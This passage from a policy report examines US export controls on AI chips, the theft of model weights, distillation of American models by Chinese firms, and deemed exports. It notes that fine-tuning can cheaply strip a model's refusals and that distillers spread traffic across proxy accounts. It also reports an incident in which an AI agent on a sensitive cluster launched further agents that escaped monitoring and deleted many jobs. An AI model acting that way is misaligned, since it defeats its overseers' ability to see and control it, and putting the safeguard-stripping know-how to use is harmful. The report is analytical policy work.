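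Renting can also hide smuggling. A company with many Chinese tenants has an innocent explanation for buying far more chips than its own country could use. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not at first find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia says it has since located nearly all of the chips. An outsider with only the purchase orders could not have told whether the missing chips were in another Malaysian warehouse or in China. This is a good argument for a single rule that requires data centres to account for both their tenants and their hardware.

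Cutting off rentals could also increase smuggling, because companies that lose their rented chips may pay more for smuggled ones. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips, which could put many second-hand chips on the market just as demand from smugglers rises. Resale within the five listed countries now generally needs a licence, but BIS will have to enforce this rule with the same few officers who already check deliveries.

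### The first weeks

Chinese companies began to react before the rule existed. On November 12, Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that some had approached data-centre operators about reserving capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). If any of these companies signed in time, a large rental gained them little, because existing customers have only the 90 days.

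Lenders were pulling back at the same time. Bankers said they had held back about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). They said this three days before BIS released its text, while investigators were looking into Megaspeed and the industry was already expecting new controls. The rule is only one of several causes of the fall in business since then.

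On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's government then told data centres not to host or serve any of the seven, and the operator DayOne cut its ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in the region that they cannot deliver servers already on order. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, and a delayed contract may still go ahead once the operator has a licence.

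The loss of future projects is harder to judge, because some of the lost capacity might never have held chips anyway. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators reserve far more electricity than they need, half of it for Chinese clients, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

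Host countries have a lot of money at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (S$38.9 billion). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply with the US rules and said that the rules would give investors clear direction, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He objected mainly to accusations that Malaysia's tenants had re-exported chips, saying that the country had received no evidence of this and that he wanted to see names and shipping documents before acting. He also said that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the rules on licensing and on data-centre services to third parties, such as the Chinese companies that rent chips there.

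## What does the theft or release of model weights undo?

A thief who copies a finished model skips the training run, the step that controls on chips and rented computing do most to prevent. Copying is quick. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is a file of about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many homes now have, the transfer takes:

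8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

Training such a model might take 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company that rented the most computing power a data centre may supply without a licence would need more than ten years to perform them.

### What a thief gains and what is still missing

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. AI companies prevent dangerous use partly by training the model to refuse, and partly with classifiers, which are programs separate from the weights that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with broad screening and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, but the two models have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5.

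A copy of the model keeps its refusals, but they are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training. The developer also cannot see what a thief asks a stolen copy, or cut off the thief's access by closing an account.

The number of chips needed to run the copy depends on how many people use it. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which barely holds the file, and a second server adds working memory. The figures below assume answers of 1,000 tokens and chips running at 10% of full speed, as in the earlier estimate for rented chips.

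| Use of the stolen model (illustrative) | Answers per day | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking unit with two servers | 68,000 | 16 |
| A rental just under the November 2026 threshold | 3.2 million | 760 |
| A service with 10 million users, ten answers each | 100 million | 23,000 |

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one uses a tenth of them, serving 10 million people takes about 2,300 chips. That is still far more than a company can rent at one site without a licence, whereas the hacking unit could buy its 16 chips from a single smuggler.

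A thief also needs staff who can adapt the model. The stolen weights of a closed model may come without the software that runs them, and they don't show how the developer made them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes that know-how as scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so nobody can take it all as one file, though some of it can leak in a short conversation. The lack of such staff and know-how matters most for a criminal group or a small state. DeepSeek and Moonshot already employ people who can train large models, and they could probably put a stolen one to use quickly.

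Finally, a stolen copy lacks the improvements its developer makes after the theft. The developer may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed such a model in August 2026 and had no plans to release it. A thief who took only the public model would have started out behind. But thieves can also target unreleased models, which only the developer's security protects.

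### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a research institute that has long worked for the US government. The scale grades defences by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

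| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
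| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3, but even that is modest for a state. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in two years. Even an expensive theft might cost an evader less than a training run, although the evader would still have to pay for chips to serve customers.

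Nobody has shown that SL5 is achievable. Nevo and colleagues judged that it was not possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic (2026) cited that judgement in February when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that sets its safety measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, proposes SL5 requirements for data centres, and an essay from the think tank IFP calls for a national sprint to reach the level.

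### How secure are the leading developers?

Anthropic concedes that it could not reliably stop a determined state. According to the blogger's summary, its current safeguards are designed to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

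The company lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access and limits on how fast data can leave. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, the 1-terabyte file takes more than nine days to copy. That gives the security team days to notice an unusual transfer, provided that someone is watching the right connection, but it doesn't block the theft.

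Anthropic has been strengthening these defences since April 2026, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It did not claim that the work had brought it to any particular RAND level.

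Outsiders rate both Anthropic and OpenAI at about SL3. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of the two companies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the finding that both are "at or just below" that level. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

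OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. Anthropic objects that RAND did the reviews without access to its internal systems. This objection is reasonable, and better access might raise a rating from just below SL3 to just above it. Better access would be unlikely to raise one to SL4, because Anthropic itself places sophisticated state attacks out of scope. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, counts insider threats among the attacks that SL3 should stop, so a company could meet Anthropic's narrower standard but not RAND's.

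The levels may also be getting harder to maintain. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). It is weak evidence about the security of weights, which developers guard more closely than most of their systems. But RAND measures attackers by headcount, time and money, and a small team that delegates much of its work to an AI model may now manage what used to take a larger team.

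Anthropic argues that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder, which is another reason to expect more attempts. Here again, attackers look for the easiest route, so a government that closes off rented chips and proxy accounts should expect some of the effort to move to theft.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

By December 5, 2026, no leading developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's closed weights. Faisal, writing about the December reviews, treats theft as a danger but mentions no case of it.

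In one lesser incident, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. These included Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the weights.

People who had been given model weights have leaked them before, without breaking into the developer's systems. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted it online within about a week. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

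The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, without the invoices and empty racks that smuggled servers leave behind. Another incident at Anthropic shows how activity on important machines can go unseen. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and that agent started others that also escaped monitoring. Staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, which a thief copying a model would not need to do. A thief would also want to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovered it might prefer not to announce it.

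### The licence that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the only attempt so far to impose a standing export licence requirement on model weights. It added the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the US control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, a code that determines which licence rules apply. A model with a trillion weights would pass the limit after about 17 trillion tokens of training, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

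According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed against approval unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close partners. Companies headquartered in those countries could have received weights without a licence if they kept them out of China and other embargoed states and stored them in a facility with specified security. The rule would also have covered closed models made abroad if their developers had trained them on controlled chips.

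Such a licence restrains companies that obey the law but not hackers, so the requirement would have done little to prevent theft except through its storage conditions. Those might have stopped a developer from keeping a copy in a poorly defended foreign data centre, which matters more as AI companies rent machines from more suppliers in more places.

The limit was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the rule would have covered no existing model when it appeared. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster recounts that companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts still applied. Nobody ever needed a licence under ECCN 4E091, so its deletion in November 2026 removed no working protection, though it did remove a legal tool that later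 governments might have used.

### The order of June 2026

BIS showed in June 2026 that it could act against a model without using ECCN 4E091. Its order to Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline until July 1. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips.

The order covered access to models on Anthropic's own machines. ECCN 4E091 would not have, because customers who send questions over a network never receive the weights. The abandoned rule also exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States and its 18 partners, while the order covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Not all of them are foreign nationals, but such an order can still keep a developer's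 own researchers from using the model they are meant to make safe.

The order quickly cut off every foreign user, which no agency could do to smuggled chips, but every American lost access too. A developer that verified nationality in advance could comply more precisely, but it would have to ask every customer for documents.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order damaged American interests by driving customers to alternatives. Besides Z.ai's release, they cite an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the order, and a Japanese model advertised as free of export-control risk. They regard all three announcements as responses to the order. That may be true of the timing and the advertising, but frontier models take so long to train that these must have been well under way before the order. The order gave foreign customers a reason to switch to products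 that were coming anyway.

### What open-weight models leave to protect

A control on closed weights protects only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks. Chinese developers in particular publish strong models, usually some months behind the best closed ones, and an American licence rule cannot stop them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think releasing open weights is narrowing the capability gap between China and the United States.

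The Diffusion Rule allowed for this. ECCN 4E091 did not cover open-weight models, or any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence. The limit would have risen each time someone released a better open model. This was sensible, since a government gains little by restricting a model when anyone can download an equivalent, but it also meant that foreign developers could narrow the American rule's coverage by releasing better open models.

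In the attack tree for running a frontier model, an open release is a free way to obtain the weights. For models of that ability, computing power is then the only barrier left, and it limits only those who want to serve many users. The Open-Weight Paradox describes common tools that run compressed versions of such models on consumer hardware, which rules about data-centre chips don't cover.

How much this matters depends on who is barred. A criminal who wants help with ordinary fraud may find last year's open model good enough. A company competing for customers wants a model close to the best, and can build its own from an open one. An intelligence service looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software may care a great deal about a lead of a few months. A closed model can still be worth stealing for the intelligence service when an open rival is released, if the rival is worse at finding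 such flaws.

Open models are also already widely used. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, in late 2024. In 2026, they report, these models made up about 61% of usage among the service's top models. The figures cover one marketplace and leave out people who use the leading companies' own apps, but they do show that many developers with a free choice find these models good enough to build on.

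The Open-Weight Paradox argues against restricting open weights. It predicts that users who lose lawful access will turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and informal copies, where nobody can watch them. It also notes that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, so a ban on open weights would leave that weakness in place. But a developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's examples, test the result and close the account, and it can do none of this once the customer has downloaded the weights. The paper proposes instead building checks into chips to prove what they are running. This would take years to reach most machines, because the chips already in use lack such checks.

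In the meantime, closed weights limit the newest abilities to the developer's approved users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was a significant advance in offensive hacking, so it held the model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can secure important software first. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report believes that the open model GLM 5.3 is already just as capable, but offers no test results. If that is right, restricting access to Mythos 5 no longer keeps this level of ability from attackers, and the remaining benefit is whatever defenders repaired before GLM 5.3 was released.

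## Can controls on data hold when a model's answers can train its rivals?

A rival can acquire part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The developer sells the same answers to millions of ordinary customers, so it has to prevent this use while still selling to everyone else. American officials wrote most of their data rules for other purposes.

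### What the data controls protect

The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data covers deals with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and with companies tied to them. It applies to data on the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. It also covers some government-related data in any amount, such as location records from listed sensitive sites. It leaves out data that doesn't concern an individual, and personal data that is already lawfully public in widely distributed media. The rule may well make tracking soldiers harder for a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't restrict the material that developers use to train general-purpose models.

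Developers start with public text, such as Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that developers everywhere have used. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an Interconnected essay by an investor who visited most of China's leading AI developers, describes a researcher there who loved it. Training examples written by experts are scarcer. American firms such as Scale and Mercor pay engineers and consultants to write them, but China has no comparable industry, and one Chinese team found the quality of local suppliers too poor to be worth using. Answers from a strong model are a cheap substitute for these expert-written examples.

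AI companies guard those answers with contracts and regional blocks. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that academics worried in 2022 and 2023 about terms forbidding them to train competing models, but that no developer acted against the smaller model builders. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). This resembles the headquarters test in the chip rules, and evaders get round it in a similar way, by having an acceptable customer place the order. Developers can't easily rely on copyright either, because a model's output is not copyrighted, according to experts quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

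### How answers become training data

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. Quanta Magazine traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, who wanted to pack the knowledge of many models working together into one. In their method, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If T(v) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and S(v) is the student's, training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

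−Σ T(v) log S(v)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 95%, "Sydney" 4% and "banana" almost zero. The student therefore also learns that "Sydney" is a more sensible mistake than "banana".

Customers of closed models don't see the full set of probabilities. They see only the token *y* that the teacher produced, so the student minimises −log S(y), just as in ordinary training on text. Most people now use "distillation" for this simpler method, which has four steps:

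1. Choose a skill that the student lacks, such as repairing large programs, and write or generate many tasks that need it.
2. Send the tasks to the teacher and save its answers, with the reasoning if possible.
3. Throw out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

A model's reasoning matters because it shows how to reach an answer. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. A teacher model can also grade the student model's work or create new exercises for it.

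A single question of this kind looks innocent. Anthropic's example is a request to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each answer reveals very little, so the loss grows with the number of answers, as it does with the number of chips. But unlike chips, saved answers are easy to copy, and so is the student model trained on them, because it is a file of weights. If its developer publishes those weights, every barred party gains access to whatever the model learned.

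### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

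The companies allegedly spread their requests over several kinds of access: the developers' own services, cloud platforms, resellers that hide the customer's identity, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocks one path, software automatically moves the traffic to another. Each developer, platform and reseller is therefore an alternative route, and switching between them takes almost no time or effort. A smuggler who loses a freight agent usually needs longer to find a new one.

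Anthropic had published more precise figures in February, counting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts might have looked ordinary on their own. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

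The agencies recommend that AI companies detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

Only the sharing between developers deals directly with the switching, because a developer acting alone can't see where blocked traffic goes next. But IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, warns that antitrust and privacy law may prevent AI companies from cooperating in this way.

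Altering answers could hurt honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a developer's million accounts are distilling, and that its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest customers. The agencies also report that distillers already check the quality of answers to spot such countermeasures.

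The US government has also considered punishing distillers. In an April memo, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The day before, a House committee had voted 43–0 for a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) and IAPS. IAPS wants the bill to also treat distillation attacks as trade-secret theft, which would make more sanctions available. Sanctions, like fines for illegal exports, would probably deter an established company such as Alibaba more than a proxy seller.

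### Replies from China

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts on them. The ministry described distillation as common practice and noted that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

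The commerce ministry is right about the practice. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites Inkling, a Western model whose developer lawfully learned from Moonshot's Kimi. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models. The American complaint is mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's reply doesn't address.

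The agencies allege that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already claimed in July. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. But July 1 was the day Fable 5 returned after the June order had taken it offline, so Moonshot could have collected answers before the order. Developers can also add distilled answers near the end of training, and can start collecting them quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The employee's reply is a good argument that K3 isn't simply a copy of Fable, but it does little to rebut the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers.

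*正听* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), attributes K3 to new designs that made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. This doesn't rule out distillation, because a design determines how efficiently a model learns but doesn't supply the examples it learns from.

The agencies' account has weaknesses. They date DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but one of the teacher models they list is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but it could not have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. These errors and oddities don't refute the main charge, which Anthropic supports with its own account records, but they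 are a reason not to rely on every detail. Anthropic is also an interested party, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls.

#### Testing a finished model for distillation

An independent test might settle such disputes. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained two groups of small "shadow" models, one on a teacher model's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test caught every distilled suspect, with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

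K3's weights are public, so outsiders could examine them. But Chen and Du used a teacher model with 7 billion weights and suspect models with 3 billion. K3 has 2.8 trillion, and training shadow models near that size would be very expensive. The web also now contains a lot of AI-written reasoning, so a developer could train on Claude's answers without opening an account.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

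The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies find the answers worth paying for, but not how much the answers improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the closest available measurements. The clearest come from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its answers to train several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

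| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student model with 7 billion weights keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Distillation cuts the computing needed for the original training by a factor of a hundred or more when judged by MATH, but only by a factor of several when judged by GPQA.

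Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, though probably less than tenfold, and it calls the evidence patchy. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cut computing needs by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold, which is a large gain but still short of parity.

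Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully, but he may be too quick to call DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At his own figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. A small campaign could therefore transfer a narrow skill, even if it did little for a whole model.

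*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mainly provide a starting point and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the approaches that worked. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that this can work without reasoning copied from another model, though less efficiently. The post adds that Chinese companies could pay their own experts to write examples, but distil mostly because it is cheaper.

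Interconnected likewise expects a complete cut-off to cause only a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. It argues that large technology groups have plenty of their own data, and notes that Anthropic had not caught any of them distilling. Soon afterwards, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September it had also named Xiaomi, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. Large groups evidently distil too, although they may depend on it less.

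Sources also disagree about how well distilled models perform. The April White House memo said that they match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, and cites the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

### What a distiller still needs

Training on the answers takes little computing. For the invented model with 100 billion weights, training on 4 billion tokens of answers requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, 1/2,500 of the operations used in its original training run. A block of rented chips just under the November 2026 threshold could finish this training in a little over two hours.

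Collecting the answers takes even less of the distiller's own computing power, because the teacher model runs on its developer's chips. Lambert describes distillation as a way for companies with more money than chips to get extra computing power, and thinks this is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

Chip controls matter before and after this step. The student must already be a capable model that its developer has trained or downloaded. Reinforcement learning then requires the student to produce huge numbers of its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Serving customers takes still more chips. Anthropic therefore argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, and IAPS wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation when it decides on chip exports and remote access.

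Distillation also takes skill. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly make a student model worse, so choosing and mixing answers is a research problem.

Finally, a rival needs new answers as the frontier moves. A developer can slow the rival by limiting its strongest model to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but it gives up sales. Interconnected suggests that tolerating some distillation might keep competitors behind, since a student model cannot surpass its teacher by copying alone. Lambert offers a counterexample. For a time, Anthropic's best model was a smaller Claude Sonnet, which he believes learned partly from the larger Opus.

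### Are some answers already controlled exports?

Export law could apply to a model's answer because of what it contains. The Commerce Department controls "technology" needed to develop, produce or use listed goods, and the State Department controls "technical data" on weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that neither definition depends on whether a person or a model produced the information. A usable missile guidance design would be equally dangerous from either source.

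For the article, a team from the Law Reform Institute tested the idea with an ITAR expert. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. They did not build anything to check that the answers were correct.

Much of the information a model can provide is public, and both sets of rules exempt published information. But the authors argue that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that answering one customer does not count as publishing. They regard the developer as the exporter because it decides who gets access. Civil penalties don't require intent, so a developer might be liable even if a user manipulated the model. Neither department has issued authoritative guidance on the question.

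Compliance would be difficult. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. Blocking every technical subject that the rules touch would make the models much less useful for legitimate work. The authors recommend setting stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and considering whether foreign models offer the same information.

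Even if this reading of the law is right, the law would not stop most distillation. The campaigns Anthropic described mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and an ordinary answer about repairing a web page is not controlled technology. A million such answers could train a strong rival, even though none of them would need a licence.

The argument applies more immediately inside AI companies, where staff may use stronger models with fewer safeguards. If a foreign engineer gets controlled information from such a model, the company may have made a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, restricted access and logs. The authors recommend that AI companies adopt such plans.

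## How much can controls on people keep in?

Controls on people are meant to limit who learns how to build advanced AI and where they take that knowledge. The United States uses export licences to restrict what foreign employees may learn at work, visas to restrict who comes to study or work, and the courts to punish people who take company secrets.

### What counts as a deemed export

An employer makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export rules, defines "release" broadly. The term includes letting a foreign colleague inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or explaining the technology in conversation. Sharing object code, the compiled form of a program, is not a deemed export.

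The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to the colleague's own country. If the colleague has ties to several countries, the one that counts is where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, whom an American employer should treat as British. Likewise, a Chinese engineer who becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The separate rules for weapons technology are stricter and count every country where a person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so the engineer would still count as Chinese under those rules.

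Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum are exempt from the licence requirement. A Chinese chip designer who receives a green card can see designs that required a licence the day before. The exemption is reasonable for people who have settled in the country, but it leaves a control that applies mainly to newer arrivals and is less likely to cover long-serving engineers, who often know the most.

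The export rules don't restrict hiring. BIS explains that a company may employ an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, and needs a licence to share technology with them only if that technology is controlled for India. If the engineer is on leave from that organisation, the company needs a licence to share any technology covered by the rules, even ordinary technology. An engineer who resigns therefore avoids the stricter requirement but can keep their old contacts.

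Two exclusions free most academic work from licensing. The first covers published information, which means anything the public can get without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. A draft sent to a foreign co-author also qualifies if the authors intend to make it public. The second covers the results of fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no secrecy restrictions. It does not cover the inputs to that research, so a university that gives a Chinese student a controlled chip design for a project may still need a licence, even if the student will publish every result.

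### Which AI know-how is on the control list?

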